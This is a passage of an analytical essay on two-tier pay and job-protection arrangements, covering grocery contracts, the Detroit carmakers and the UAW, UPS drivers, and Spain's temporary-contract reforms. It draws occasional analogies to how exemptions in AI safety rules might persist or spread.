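
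The final 1987 contract abolished tiers for baggers, the lowest-paid workers. It also promised to raise about 2,500 low-tier cashiers and food clerks in urban stores to the high-tier rate within four years. But cashiers and food clerks hired in those stores from September 1988 would start on a third scale. After four years they would earn about 17 percent less than the merged rate. Nearly half the respondents to the 1986 survey had predicted a third tier, and few had wanted one.

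For those two jobs, the contract reset both conditions that make tiers a political problem. The experienced low-tier workers would join the high tier, and the new low tier began with no members and no seniority. The company closed a gap that had become contentious and opened a larger one that nobody yet had reason to oppose. Lawmakers could do something similar with AI by bringing older exempt systems under a rule while creating an exemption for the next group. A count of newly covered systems would miss the new exemption.

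### What managers thought tiers cost them

Employers had reasons to renew tiers even where workers complained. Martin and Heetderks report two surveys of managers at firms that used tiers. Essick surveyed personnel administrators and heard from 123 companies with tiers, and Jacoby and Mitchell surveyed managers in the Los Angeles area.

| Managers' view of the effect of tiers | Essick | Jacoby and Mitchell |
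|---|---|---|
| Worse morale | 38% | 50% |
| Lower productivity | 9% | 24% |
| Higher productivity | 24% | 13% |
| Worse relations with the union | 32% | 36% |
| Better relations with the union | 20% | 13% |

Many managers believed that tiers had damaged morale, but most saw no effect on productivity. These are impressions, and managers who had chosen tiers may have been inclined to defend their choice. Essick also obtained resignation figures from 76 companies and found essentially no difference between the year before tiers began and the latest 12 months. About two-thirds of Essick's companies with tiers planned to extend them, for example by covering more groups of workers or widening the gap.

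The managers Jacoby and Mitchell studied expected collective bargaining to merge permanent tiers eventually, but in groceries this was slow to happen. Martin and Heetderks cite a 1989 study of large grocery contracts by Sichenze, which found that 88 percent of the contracts with wage tiers had permanent ones.

### How newspapers miscounted

In the late 1980s, newspapers reported that two-tier pay was disappearing across the country. They relied on the Bureau of National Affairs, which found two-tier wage plans in 11 percent of the settlements it examined in 1985 and 5 percent in 1988. Martin and Heetderks explain that the reporters had mistaken a count of one year's settlements for a count of all contracts in force.

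Most contracts ran for three years, so a plan agreed in 1987 would normally still apply in 1988 without appearing in the 1988 figures. The Bureau also counted only new or changed plans. If an employer adopted tiers in 1984 and renewed them unaltered in 1987, the plan could drop out of the statistics even though every worker stayed on the same scale. A falling percentage showed that fewer employers were adopting or revising tiers, but the total number of tiered plans in force could still have been rising.

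The Bureau recorded the removal of tiers in 4 settlements in 1985, 3 in 1986, 15 in 1987 and 5 in 1988. In the last two of those years, 127 settlements created or modified them, more than six times as many as the 20 that removed them. "Modified" covers improvements as well as cuts, so the comparison is cruder than it looks. The Bureau gave more detail on temporary plans:

| | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
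| New temporary plans | 27 | 14 |
| Plans that lengthened the climb to full pay | 6 | 1 |
| Plans that shortened it | 1 | 6 |
| Settlements that removed tiers of any kind | 15 | 5 |

New plans still outnumbered removals in both years, so Martin and Heetderks had good reason to think that the number of contracts with tiers was growing. By 1988, though, the changes to existing temporary plans mostly favoured the low tier. Tiers were spreading more slowly and becoming milder, but they were not disappearing. Anyone tracking AI rules could make the same mistake as the newspapers, because the old exemptions may all remain in force in a year when lawmakers write few new ones.

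### The forecast and the Southern California dispute

Martin and Heetderks predicted that the share of contracts with tiers would peak in the early to mid-1990s and then fall, and that temporary tiers would replace many permanent ones. They expected unions to prefer other ways of controlling labour costs, such as profit sharing and lump-sum payments. But they thought unions would probably still choose tiers over a pay cut for everyone if employers rejected those alternatives.

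The grocery workers' union, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), had already tried to move away from tiers. The Retail Clerks and the Meat Cutters had formed the UFCW in 1979, and it negotiated more two-tier settlements than any other union. In February 1985 its executive board adopted the goal of eliminating tiers, although its president would still accept temporary ones. Later that year an eight-week strike and lockout involved 22,000 workers in Southern California. The unions avoided permanent tiers there but accepted temporary ones and lower-paid job categories.

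Eighteen years later, the union lost a much longer dispute in the same region. Workers at Vons, Ralphs and Albertsons were on strike or locked out for 141 days, until the end of February 2004. According to UFCW's *Food and Commercial Workers Union Leads Nationwide Revival of Worker Bargaining Strength*, the strikers kept much of their own wages and benefits, but the employers won severe limits on what new employees would get. Merrefield's *Three Years Later* reports that the top rate for new hires was $15.10 an hour, down from $17.90 under the previous contract, and took far longer to reach.

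Martin and Heetderks had allowed for this exception, in which a union chooses tiers when the alternative is a heavier loss for current members. One region's contracts can't show what share of all contracts had tiers, so the case doesn't refute their forecast that tiers would decline nationally. But it shows that a union with a policy against tiers, and two decades' experience of them, could still be made to accept a new tier. The stoppage cost Ralphs and Albertsons $1.5 billion in sales, according to Capital & Main. Yet Jordan's *What the Grocery Defeat Means* quotes the chief executive of Kroger, which owned Ralphs, as saying that the final contract was "less costly to Kroger" than its pre-strike offer.

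The new tier lasted only until the next contract. By the summer of 2007, about 33,000 of the 65,000 workers at the three chains were on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grocery union fought for unity*. If the workforce stayed the same size, about a fifth of the senior workers must have left each year for newcomers to become the majority by then.

The article also cites union enrolment data analysed by Ken Jacobs of the University of California, Berkeley. Under the two-tier contract, annual turnover rose from 19 to 32 percent overall, and from 29 to 52 percent among workers in their first year. Having more new workers would raise overall turnover, but it can't explain the increase among first-year workers. Lower pay and a wait of 12 to 18 months for health insurance are plausible reasons for that increase. The chains replied that their turnover was in line with other markets. A before-and-after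 comparison also can't separate the effect of the tiers from the aftermath of the strike.

Turnover this high had helped keep Mayway's tiers stable by filling the low tier with newcomers. In Southern California, store managers and senior workers complained about turnover because they were constantly working with untrained staff. Whether turnover protects a two-tier plan probably depends on how much it costs to replace workers who leave, and on whether employers expect a single pay scale to persuade workers to stay.

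In July 2007, 87 percent of those who voted approved a contract with one pay scale. Even if low-tier workers cast half the votes and all voted yes, about three-quarters of high-tier voters must have voted yes too. Senior workers had their own reasons to approve the contract, since it gave them their first raise in five years, worth $1.65 an hour over four years for experienced food clerks. The employers said they could afford the improvements because the union had accepted measures to control health costs.

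New hires could therefore reach the top pay rate again, and their wait for health insurance fell to six months. But the contract kept one distinction based on hiring date. Workers hired before the strike would still pay no health insurance premiums, while former low-tier workers and all future hires would pay $7 to $15 a week, even after five and a half years, when they qualified for the same insurance plan as their senior colleagues.

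## Detroit carmakers and UPS: tiers ended by strikes and strike threats

From 2007 to 2023, the Detroit carmakers General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler (part of Stellantis since 2021) paid many newer workers less than longer-serving ones for the same work. The United Auto Workers (UAW) ended most of the wage gap with a six-week strike in 2023, but workers hired since 2007 still have no traditional pension or retiree health care. At the delivery company UPS, a lower tier for drivers lasted five years, and the threat of a strike was enough to end it.

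### The second tier, 2007 to 2011

The three carmakers' share of the US market fell from 67 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2007, according to the Chicago Fed's *Recent UAW Contracts with Ford, GM, and Stellantis* (2023). By then they were spending about $78 on labour per hour worked, including benefits for retirees.

The 2007 contracts froze the base pay of existing workers and put new workers on a lower tier. New workers started at $14 an hour, about half what existing production workers earned (Dziczek 2012, *An Analysis of the 2011 UAW-Detroit Three Contracts*). Lower-tier workers also had a cheaper health plan, and a retirement account instead of a pension. In the same contracts, the companies handed responsibility for retirees' health care to an independent trust that the companies would fund.

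The tier saved little at first because the companies were shrinking. Their US employment fell from about 251,000 in 2007 to 170,000 in 2009, and in 2012 low-tier workers were only about 12 percent of the workforce. Hourly labour costs had already dropped by roughly $20, so most of that saving must have come from other concessions, such as the transfer of retirees' health care.

GM and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009. The US government rescued them on the condition that they match the labour costs of foreign carmakers' American plants, which were about $10 an hour lower. The UAW suspended cost-of-living raises and gave up the right to strike until 2015. The companies also paid older workers to leave so they could hire cheaper ones. An employer can make a lower-paid tier grow faster by buying out workers in the higher-paid one.

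The 2011 contracts narrowed the pay gap by raising the low-tier maximum to $19.28 and giving high-tier workers bonuses but no raise. They also added a tier in retirement benefits. The companies had been paying 6.4 percent of low-tier workers' earnings into their retirement accounts, but cut this to 4 percent for anyone hired later.

The UAW did win limits on the size of the low tier. Ford could have no more than 20 percent of its workers on it, while GM and Chrysler had no limit until September 2015, when a 25 percent cap was due to take effect. A cap moves workers up as a merger date does, but it depends on the number of workers in the tier instead of the passage of time. Once the low tier is full, the company must promote someone before it can hire another worker at the lower rate. Ford had begun making such promotions by the summer of 2015, according to Just Auto.

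Some people on the company side thought the tier had saved jobs. Art Schwartz, a retired GM negotiator, told Fortune (2015) that GM's assembly plant in Orion Township, Michigan, would probably have closed without it.

### The 2015 votes

Chrysler had hired fastest, and 45 percent of its roughly 36,000 hourly workers were on the low tier in 2015. To meet the 25 percent cap, it would have had to move about 7,000 of them to the higher rate. The UAW bargained with Chrysler first, and their deal had no cap. Michigan Public (2015) reported that low-tier pay would top out at $25.35 an hour and high-tier pay at $30. Once the older workers retired, nobody in production would have earned the higher rate.

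Workers wore "No Two Tier" T-shirts on the shop floor, and all but three local unions voted against the deal, according to Jacobin's *Against the New Normal* (2016). Overall, 65 percent of voters rejected it. UAW members had not rejected a national contract since 1982, according to Fortune (2015).

The second version let existing low-tier workers climb to the high-tier rate over eight years, and 77 percent approved it. It cost Chrysler no more than the first because the negotiators had shifted money towards current workers (Dziczek 2016, *2015 Auto Contracts Wrap-Up*). Future production workers would reach only $22.50 after four years, and new temporary workers would get the old low-tier scale. The contract lasted only four years, so the second half of the eight-year climb depended on the next negotiation.

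The table compares the size of the low tier with the votes. Estimates for Ford vary between sources.

| Company and vote | Low-tier share of workforce, 2015 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysler, first deal | 45% | 35% |
| Chrysler, second deal | 45% | 77% |
| Ford | 25–29% | 51% |
| GM | 20% | 55% |

Low-tier workers were a minority at all three companies, so they could not have defeated a contract alone. If both tiers voted at the same rate, more than a third of Chrysler's high-tier voters must have rejected the first deal, even if every low-tier voter rejected it. Under the same assumption, about half of the low-tier voters must have approved the second deal, even if every high-tier voter approved it.

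A large minority can still decide a vote if it finds allies. Labor Notes' *Auto Workers Say* (2015), from a magazine for union activists, makes this argument about Chrysler, whose low tier formed a bigger bloc than those at Ford or GM. Opposition did rise with the size of the low tier if we count only the first vote at each company. But Ford and GM workers voted on different and generally better offers, and three companies are too few to separate the effect of the offer from that of the tier. The two Chrysler votes are easier to compare because the workforce was the same. Changing the terms raised support there by 42 percentage points within weeks.

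At GM, some of the strongest opposition to the contract came from skilled tradespeople, such as electricians and toolmakers, who had no lower wage scale. Almost 60 percent of them rejected the contract, while 58 percent of production workers approved it. UAW rules required both groups to agree, but the leadership investigated the tradespeople's reasons and then declared the contract ratified.

### Temporary workers and the 2019 strike

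The 2015 contracts gave existing low-tier workers a way to reach full pay, but also let the companies hire cheaper kinds of workers instead. Labor Notes counted at least seven pay tiers in production alone. Workers who made axles and other parts had their own lower pay scales, and temporary workers were paid less than most of them.

Chrysler and GM were already using temporary workers for 5 to 10 percent of all hours, and Ford for less than 1 percent. Dziczek expected these shares to rise because lower pay for new temporary workers would offset the raises for permanent ones. Chrysler had previously used temporary workers mainly on Mondays and Fridays, but could now use them on any day. Hiring people as temporary workers, whom the new pay path did not cover, was a form of sorting, and some remained temporary for years.

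In 2019 the UAW went on strike at GM for 40 days. Under the resulting contracts, permanent production workers already on the payroll would reach the full rate of about $32 an hour within four years, while those hired later would need eight. GM and Ford agreed to make full-time temporary workers permanent after two or three years of continuous service. Chrysler promised only to prefer them when it filled permanent jobs.

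Dziczek (2020), in *What the D3-UAW contracts mean for U.S. auto manufacturing*, concluded that the contracts had ended the tiers for production workers already on the payroll. But new temporary workers at GM would earn a flat $16.67, and some workers at its components plants would never earn more than $22.50. As at the supermarket chain Mayway, the union had twice improved the prospects of workers who could vote while accepting worse terms for future hires.

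### What the 2023 strike changed

In 2021, after two former UAW presidents had gone to jail in a corruption scandal, members voted to elect their top officers directly instead of leaving the choice to convention delegates. Shawn Fain won the presidency in 2023 on a platform of "No Corruption, No Concessions, No Tiers" and took office less than six months before the carmakers' contracts expired.

Labor Notes' *Auto Workers Ratify New Contracts at the Big 3* reports that the union struck all three companies at once, but only at selected plants. About 13,000 workers walked out on 15 September, and the number grew to about 50,000 of the companies' 146,000 UAW members. The union eventually shut each company's most profitable truck plant. Ford had offered a 9 percent raise before the strike, according to Fortune's *UAW crows that its strike against automakers paved victory* (2023). The final contracts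 raised pay by 25 percent over four and a half years and restored cost-of-living increases.

Permanent workers would reach the top rate in three years instead of eight. Workers at axle plants, components plants and parts warehouses moved to the main pay scale, which gave those at two Ford axle plants immediate raises of 53 to 88 percent. Full-time temporary workers with more than 90 days' service would become permanent at once, and future ones would become permanent after nine months.

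GM and Stellantis also agreed to extend the contracts to their joint-venture battery plants, whose workers had not been covered before. New hires there would earn up to 75 percent of the assembly-plant rate, which created a new tier but was still a large improvement. At Ultium, a GM joint venture in Ohio, starting pay rose from $16 an hour earlier that year to $27. Ultium workers approved the contract with 97 percent in favour.

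Many longer-serving workers were less pleased with the contracts. About 68 percent of voters approved them at Ford and Stellantis, but only 54.7 percent did at GM. *After a too-close-to-call wobble, the UAW just ratified its new contract* (Krisher, 2023) reports that long-serving GM employees objected to getting smaller raises than newer colleagues and wanted larger pension increases. One calculated that her hourly pay had risen by only $7 since 2006. A union that closes a wage gap by giving the low tier larger raises therefore risks losing the votes of the high tier, even when nobody's pay falls.

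### Why the retirement tier stayed

The union had also demanded pensions and retiree health care for everyone hired since 2007. The companies refused both but agreed to raise their contributions to these workers' individual retirement accounts from 6.4 percent of wages to 10 percent.

Cost is the best-documented reason. A carmaker that pays into a worker's retirement account owes nothing more once it makes the payment, and the worker bears the risk that the investments do badly. If it instead promises a pension to a 30-year-old in 2023, it may still be paying in 2080, and it cannot know how much it will need. Fain told members that the companies had refused to have this liability on their books.

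They had recently seen such promises go wrong. Dziczek reported in 2012 that all three companies' pension plans were underfunded. In 2010, the retiree health trusts had $58.8 billion in assets against $79.1 billion in obligations.

Changes to other benefits support this explanation. Ford and GM gave low-tier workers the same health insurance as their colleagues in 2015, and Chrysler did so in 2019. GM ended a difference in holiday entitlement in 2023. The carmakers pay for these benefits only while someone works for them, so they were willing to equalise current benefits as well as wages, but not to take on new long-term obligations.

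AI rules may divide in the same way. A developer has more reason to resist an extension of liability than an extension of testing, because it can estimate the cost of testing a model before release but not what it might owe for harm that appears years later.

A pension gap is also less visible than a wage gap. Two people on the same assembly line can compare their pay every week, but someone hired at 25 in 2008 was only 40 at the time of the strike and still far from retirement. Workers did know about the gap, and the president of the local union at GM's plant in Wentzville, Missouri, called pensions and retiree health care "a huge topic". The lower visibility may partly explain why the demand was slow to build, but not why the companies rejected it in 2023.

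Higher wages were easier to win than pensions because the carmakers had to compete with other employers on pay. They could recruit without offering pensions, which private employers had been phasing out for decades, as Stabley (2023) points out in *What the United Auto Workers will gain in their historic contracts*.

The union's makeup did little to protect the retirement tier. The Wentzville president estimated that 70 to 75 percent of workers there had joined since 2007. The plant voted against the contract, but members across GM approved it. For the many newer workers still climbing the pay scale, rejecting it would have delayed raises of 20 to 46 percent, with no assurance that a longer strike would win pensions.

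The share of GM's autoworkers without a pension and retiree health care has kept growing, and reached 80 percent according to a statement by Fain (UAW, 2026). If the low tier grew from 20 percent in 2015 to 80 percent in 2026 in a workforce of constant size, about 12 percent of the older workers must have left each year. Dziczek had expected retirements of no more than 5 or 6 percent a year at GM. Buyouts probably account for some of the difference, and the later figure may include parts workers and former temporary workers whom the earlier one left out. Even so, the low tier for retirement benefits has survived with a large majority of workers in it, while the path to full pay began when low-tier workers were still a minority.

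### After the strike, and the aims for 2028

The 2023 contracts soon affected workers they did not cover. Toyota raised pay by about 9 percent and cut the time to reach its top rate from six years to three, and Honda and Hyundai also announced raises. Volkswagen workers in Tennessee voted to join the UAW in April 2024 and won a first contract in February 2026. Daimler Truck agreed in April 2024, two hours before its labor contract expired, to end its wage tiers, according to Labor Notes' *Auto Worker Delegates Back Union's Fighting Direction at UAW Convention* (2026).

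Non-union carmakers had a reason to match the pay, because higher wages might dissuade their workers from joining the union. The tactic failed at Volkswagen, where a member of the bargaining committee said an unexpected 11 percent raise had led people to wonder what they could get if they organised. The UAW lost the union vote at Mercedes in Alabama in May 2024.

The part of the industry under UAW contracts is still shrinking. Rinberg (2026) criticises the union from the left in *The UAW Needs a Strategy for the Future of Manufacturing* and puts non-union producers' share of the market at nearly two-thirds. GM has laid off more than 1,000 workers at one Ultium battery plant, closed a second to refit it and sold a third. Stellantis promised in 2023 to reopen its assembly plant in Belvidere, Illinois, but had not done so by June 2026. The union filed a grievance over delays there in 2024 (Fortune,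 2024).

The contracts therefore became more equal while covering a smaller share of car production. This decline began long before 2007, so tiers did not cause it, and the wage increases of 2023 are only one of the things that may have affected it since. The same could happen with AI if lawmakers removed every exemption for the developers a rule covers while a growing share of models came from developers outside its reach.

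The contracts expire on 30 April 2028, and the UAW has asked other unions to time theirs so that they can strike together the next day. In June 2026, its convention voted to let the strike fund grow to $1.3 billion before members' dues fall. Delegates also changed who counts as a retired member, a status that includes the right to vote for the union's top officers. Previously, only people who retired with a UAW pension qualified, so workers hired since 2007, who do not get that pension, would have lost their vote when they retired.

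Fain won a second term in October 2026 with 68 percent of the vote. Car workers interviewed for Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026) named pensions and retiree health care as key reasons for supporting him. But only a little over 10 percent of the union's million active and retired members returned ballots, so the result is weak evidence of how many would strike over retirement. Rinberg argues that winning these retirement benefits would roughly restore pre-2008 standards in unionised assembly plants, but for fewer workers and probably with lower wages after inflation.

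### UPS: a driver tier that lasted five years

UPS created its driver tier in 2018, when it was not in a crisis like Detroit's. Its contract with the Teamsters union added a class of drivers who could also load packages and work weekends, and who earned less than regular drivers. They became known as 22.4 drivers, after the contract article that created them. Teamsters leaders argued that regular drivers would be protected, because wherever UPS used 22.4 drivers, it could not fill regular driving jobs with outside hires.

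Many members disagreed. *Put Our Issues on the Table at UPS*, by Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a dissident group within the union, called the new tier the main reason for voting no. Nobody was working as a 22.4 driver yet, so the opposition came from existing members who feared that UPS would give their work to lower-paid colleagues.

Teamsters' *UPS and UPS Freight Contract Ratification Update* (2018) reports that members voted 50,248 to 42,356 against the contract. The leadership ratified the contract anyway. Under the union's constitution, a simple majority could reject a final offer only if at least half of the eligible members voted. Turnout was 44.3 percent, so rejection required two-thirds of the votes, but the opponents had 54.2 percent.

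If about 12,000 more members had voted, turnout would have reached half. Opponents would then have needed only about 2,000 of those extra votes for a majority, so the contract would have failed even if four-fifths of the extra voters had supported it. HuffPost reported that part-time workers, whom the contract affected less, were probably less likely to vote. At UPS Freight, a separate division, 66.2 percent of members voted, so a simple majority was enough to reject their contract.

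The leadership said the constitution gave it no choice. A driver who observed the count argued in Labor Notes' *Updated* that using the rule was a political decision, since leaders had not used it in the previous round. The constitution allowed them to accept either the final offer or "such additional provisions as can be negotiated", so they were at least free to seek better terms.

In 2021 a union convention abolished the two-thirds rule, and members elected Sean O'Brien, a critic of the 2018 contract, as president. Facing a strike when the contract expired at the end of July 2023, UPS agreed to make all 22.4 drivers regular drivers, and 86 percent of voters approved the new contract. Regular drivers had opposed the tier from the start, so the union did not need to wait until lower-tier drivers were a majority.

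The agreement left a large gap between drivers and part-time workers, most of whom load and sort packages. Full-time drivers' top pay would average about $49 an hour by the end of the contract, and part-time pay would start at $21. The agreement also set different terms for part-timers based on when they were hired. Existing part-timers would earn at least $21 immediately and receive the contract's later general raises, while new hires would start at $21 and advance only to $23.

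## Spain and Italy: job protection for only some workers

Employment protection laws resemble AI safety rules more than pay scales do, because they restrict what firms may do and the state enforces them. Spain in 1984 and Italy in 2015 loosened these restrictions for new hires but kept them for existing workers. Spain then spent almost four decades trying to undo the result. A reform in December 2021 cut the share of employees on temporary contracts from 25 percent to about 17 percent, but some of the insecurity moved into nominally permanent jobs.

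### Spain frees temporary contracts

Spain's 1980 Workers' Statute kept strict rules on dismissal, partly to win union support for the transition to democracy, according to *Reforming an insider-outsider labor market* (Bentolila, Dolado and Jimeno, 2012). A firm that dismissed a permanent worker for accepted economic reasons owed 20 days' pay for each year of service. If a court found the dismissal unfair, the firm owed 45 days' pay per year, up to 42 months' pay. Courts usually interpreted the list of accepted reasons narrowly.

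By 1984 about a fifth of Spain's labour force was unemployed. The government left permanent contracts alone but let firms use temporary ones, previously limited to seasonal work and stand-ins, for any kind of job. These contracts lasted from six months to three years, after which the firm had to make the worker permanent or let them go. Severance for temporary workers was 12 days' pay per year of service, so dismissing one after three years cost 36 days' pay, while dismissing a permanent worker after the same time could cost 135.

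*Reforming Dual Labor Markets* (Conde-Ruiz, García and colleagues, 2023) describes the reform as a desperate measure that was supposed to be temporary. But firms soon hired as many as 95 percent of new employees on temporary contracts, and by the early 1990s more than 30 percent of all employees had them.

### Why protected workers accept a second tier

Saint-Paul's *On the Political Economy of Labor Market Flexibility* (1993) uses a model to explain why governments loosened the rules only for new hires. When dismissal is cheaper, firms fire more people and hire more. People with jobs immediately face a higher risk of being fired, but benefit from the extra hiring only if they become unemployed. The model also assumes that each further increase in firing raises hiring by less. Under these assumptions, people with jobs always lose from a general cut in protection. They are the majority, so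 they can block it even if it would reduce unemployment.

Now suppose the cut applies only to new contracts. The value of holding a protected job is

V = (w + sU) / (r + q + s)

where *w* is the wage, *s* is the rate at which firms fire protected workers, *U* is the value of being unemployed, *r* is the rate at which people discount the future and *q* is the retirement rate. The reform changes only *U*, which rises if jobs become easier to find. Protected workers therefore gain whenever the unemployed do. They keep their own security and would find new work sooner if they lost their jobs.

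But firms no longer create protected jobs, so the protected group shrinks. If a fifth of the labour force is unemployed and 15 percent of protected jobs end each year, protected workers lose their majority in about three years. Temporary workers and the unemployed could then vote to remove everyone's protection. Protected workers who foresee this may reject the first reform.

A conversion clause, like Spain's three-year limit, can reassure permanent workers because it keeps adding to their number, so they may never lose their majority. Temporary workers also have a reason to defend permanent contracts, because they expect to get one. Saint-Paul assumes that the limit moves about 30 percent of temporary workers into permanent jobs each year. If 15 percent of permanent jobs also end each year, the temporary share of employment settles at 0.15 / (0.30 + 0.15), or one third.

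Spain's share did stay at around 33 percent in the 1990s, as Dolado, García Serrano and Jimeno report in *Drawing Lessons from the Boom of Temporary Jobs in Spain*. The close match is partly luck, because firms had a strong reason to replace temporary workers just before the deadline. Bentolila and colleagues calculate the severance pay for a ten-year job under the rules of about 2011. A firm that made a worker permanent after two years and dismissed them after ten would typically owe 376 days' pay. If it filled the job with five temporary workers, one after another, it would owe a total of 80.

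By the mid-2000s, firms were making only about 6 percent of temporary workers permanent each year. At that rate, the same formula gives a temporary share of 71 percent. The actual share was still about a third, so permanent jobs must have ended less often than Saint-Paul assumed, or firms must have hired some permanent workers directly.

### The buffer and the honeymoon

Temporary workers can also strengthen the bargaining position of permanent ones. Bentolila and Dolado argued in 1994 that firms dismiss temporary workers first when business is bad, because they cost less to dismiss. Permanent workers can then push for higher wages without putting their own jobs at risk.

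This buffer worked well in the recession that began in 2007. The number of employees on temporary contracts fell by around 30 percent, while permanent employment did not drop below its 2007 level until early 2011. Between late 2007 and late 2010, employment fell by 42 percent among people aged 16 to 24 and rose by 2 percent among those aged 45 to 54. Bentolila and colleagues cite an estimate that 99 percent of the jobs lost in the first two years belonged to people outside the unions.

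The buffer probably made the two-tier system harder to reform. In later work, Saint-Paul found that governments tend to change labour laws when unemployment is rising, because protected workers then fear for their own jobs. A buffer gives those workers less reason to fear, but the two-tier system leaves everyone else more exposed to unemployment. Bentolila and colleagues report a simulation in which Spain had France's smaller gap in dismissal costs, and Spanish unemployment rose from 8 to 14 percent by the end of 2009 instead of to 19 percent.

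Governments had introduced temporary contracts to create jobs, and at first employment rose. Boeri and Garibaldi (2007), in *Two Tier Reforms of Employment Protection*, call this early gain a "honeymoon" because it cannot last. For example, a firm might want 120 workers in good years and 80 in bad ones, but always keep 100 because dismissing them is so expensive. Once it can use temporary contracts, it adds 20 workers in good years and drops them in bad ones, so its average employment rises to 110. As its permanent workers retire, it replaces them with temporary ones, until it employs 120 people in good years and 80 in bad years and the average is back to 100.

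Boeri and Garibaldi found evidence for the effect in data on Italian firms from 1995 to 2000. In a 2005 draft, they already saw signs that the job gains were fading. Campanale and Turino used a different model fitted to Italian data and also found that such reforms had no long-run effect on total employment. A government that evaluates a partial reform after two or three years may therefore credit it with benefits that will disappear. The same could happen with an AI exemption if it brought new products quickly and harm only later.

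### Repairs that failed, 1994 to 2012

Spain tried repeatedly to reduce temporary work. The table lists the main changes.

| Year | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Ended the 1984 contract and again required a temporary reason for temporary hiring |
| 1997 | Created a permanent contract with 33 days' severance per year for unfair dismissal instead of 45, closed to most workers aged 30 to 44 |
| 2002 | Let firms avoid court by paying the unfair-dismissal rate immediately |
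| 2010 | Opened the 33-day contract to more workers; began raising severance for temporary workers from 8 to 12 days; capped project-based contracts at three years |
| 2012 | Cut severance for unfair dismissal to 33 days per year for permanent contracts generally, up to 24 months' pay |

None of these reforms ended firms' reliance on temporary work. The authorities barely enforced the 1994 requirement. From 1997, firms could claim rebates on social security contributions for permanent hires, but many dismissed the workers as soon as the rebates expired. In 2011 the government relaxed the limit on successive temporary contracts that it had introduced a year earlier.

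Spain changed its employment protection rules in nearly half of the years from 1980 to 2007, yet the division between protected and unprotected workers hardly moved. This pattern is almost the opposite of drift, and it suggests that frequent amendments to a rule are poor evidence that its coverage is changing.

The share of employees on temporary contracts fell from 34.6 percent in 2006 to 21.9 percent in early 2013, mainly because temporary workers lost their jobs. It later returned to about 26 percent. The less protected group can therefore shrink without anyone gaining protection.

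Saint-Paul's model correctly predicts the timing of some reforms. Temporary workers and the unemployed together outnumbered permanent employees when Spain passed the reforms of 1994 and 1997. They then became a minority, and Spain passed no major labour reform during the long boom that followed. But the model also predicts that such a majority will strip permanent workers of their protection, and this did not happen in the 1990s. The 1997 reform weakened protection only on new permanent contracts, and only for certain groups.

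This may be partly because temporary workers had little voice in the unions that negotiated the 1997 reform with employers. In 2006, 8 percent of private-sector temporary workers belonged to a union, compared with 19 percent of permanent workers. Voting rules also excluded about 30 percent of employees from the workplace elections that determine which unions can bargain.

The 2010 reform fits the model less well. Temporary workers and the unemployed were only about 42 percent of the total, and unions and employers had failed to agree on anything in more than two years of talks. Bentolila and colleagues attribute the reform to pressure from financial markets. In the five weeks before it passed, the extra interest Spain paid to borrow compared with Germany more than doubled.

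### The reform of December 2021

The next major reform also had an outside cause. In its recovery plan, which the EU was helping to fund, Spain had committed to act by the end of 2021. The government reached an agreement with unions and employers and approved the reform five days later, on 28 December. According to *A primer on the 2022 Spanish Labour Reform*, Parliament approved it in February 2022, and the law also aimed to reverse parts of the 2012 reform.

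Earlier reforms had mostly tried to make permanent contracts more attractive. *Does limiting temporary work improve employment stability?* (Felgueroso, García-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reform restricted temporary contracts directly. It abolished the project-based contract, which could last up to three years. Apart from training contracts, firms could now use temporary contracts only to replace an absent worker or to meet a temporary increase in business, normally for no more than six months. They also had to pay a surcharge on contracts shorter than 30 days.

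The law gave firms time to adjust. Domenech and Garcia (2022) note in *Reforma laboral y temporalidad* that firms could keep using the old types of contract until 30 March 2022, and that fixed-term contracts signed before 31 December 2021 could run for their full permitted length. This grandfathering would end on its own as the contracts expired.

The law left the cost of dismissing ordinary permanent workers unchanged, but it let firms make wider use of a flexible alternative, the intermittent permanent contract. This contract lets a firm suspend a worker at no cost when there is little to do and call them back later. Firms had used it mainly for seasonal jobs, and the law opened it to other intermittent work, subcontractors and temporary work agencies.

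Temporary contracts then fell further than after any previous reform. In Spain's labour force survey, the temporary share dropped from 25 percent to about 17 percent by 2023, still above the European average of 12 percent. CaixaBank Research's *Employment stability improves in Spain* reports a larger fall, from an average of 29.7 percent in 2014–2019 to 12.7 percent in 2024, though its figures do not match the survey's.

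Bentolila and colleagues warned in 2012 that severe restrictions on temporary contracts would prevent job creation unless permanent workers also lost some protection. The reform has not stopped employment from growing so far. Employment reached a record 22.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Europa Press' *El paro sube en 95.900 personas en verano* (2026), though other causes may have offset some harm from the reform.

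### How much of the fall was relabelling

A worker whose contract changes from temporary to permanent may lose the job just as soon. Conde-Ruiz and colleagues therefore distinguish "contractual" temporary work, which depends on the type of contract, from "empirical" temporary work, which means short jobs and frequent spells of unemployment. Using daily social security records for the whole country, they found that the reform sharply reduced contractual temporary work but hardly affected empirical temporary work. Firms created and ended jobs at much the same rate as before.

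Felgueroso and colleagues studied 177,541 people who started their first job before 30. The table shows the type of contract they started on.

| First contract | 2014–2021 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 86% | 46% |
| Intermittent permanent | 1% | 21% |
| Ordinary permanent | 13% | 33% |

About half of the fall in temporary contracts was matched by a rise in intermittent ones. This looks like sorting, since firms moved to the flexible form that the law still allowed. Conde-Ruiz and colleagues found that periods of work under intermittent contracts had become less than half as long as before the reform. But these workers benefit from keeping a link to the employer while they are idle, which Domenech and Garcia expected to help them build up experience.

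A rise in ordinary permanent jobs matched the other half of the fall, but these jobs also became shorter. The chance that a typical new entrant's ordinary permanent job would last a year fell from about 75 percent to below 60 percent. A firm can end a permanent contract without severance during a probation period of up to six months, so the contract offers little protection at first.

These shorter jobs do not prove that firms were evading the law. Many of the new permanent jobs would previously have been temporary, so the average length of permanent jobs would have fallen even if every job had lasted as long as before. Dismissals also did not become a larger share of departures. Among entrants with ordinary permanent contracts, about 60 percent of departures were voluntary both before and after the reform.

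To estimate the reform's own effect, Felgueroso and colleagues compared two groups of provinces, one of which had used more temporary contracts than the local mix of industries would predict. Before the reform, entrants in that group were 7 percentage points less likely than those in the other group to start on a permanent contract, and their first jobs were 21 days shorter on average. The reform closed 87 percent of the gap in contracts but only 40 percent of the gap in job length. It therefore made jobs somewhat more stable in the provinces where firms had relied most on temporary work, but by much less than the change in contracts suggests.

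*La reforma laboral de 2021* reports a more favourable result: new entrants' contracts lasted 25 percent longer after the reform than in 2011–2012. But Spain was in a deep slump then, so the comparison makes the reform look more effective than it was.

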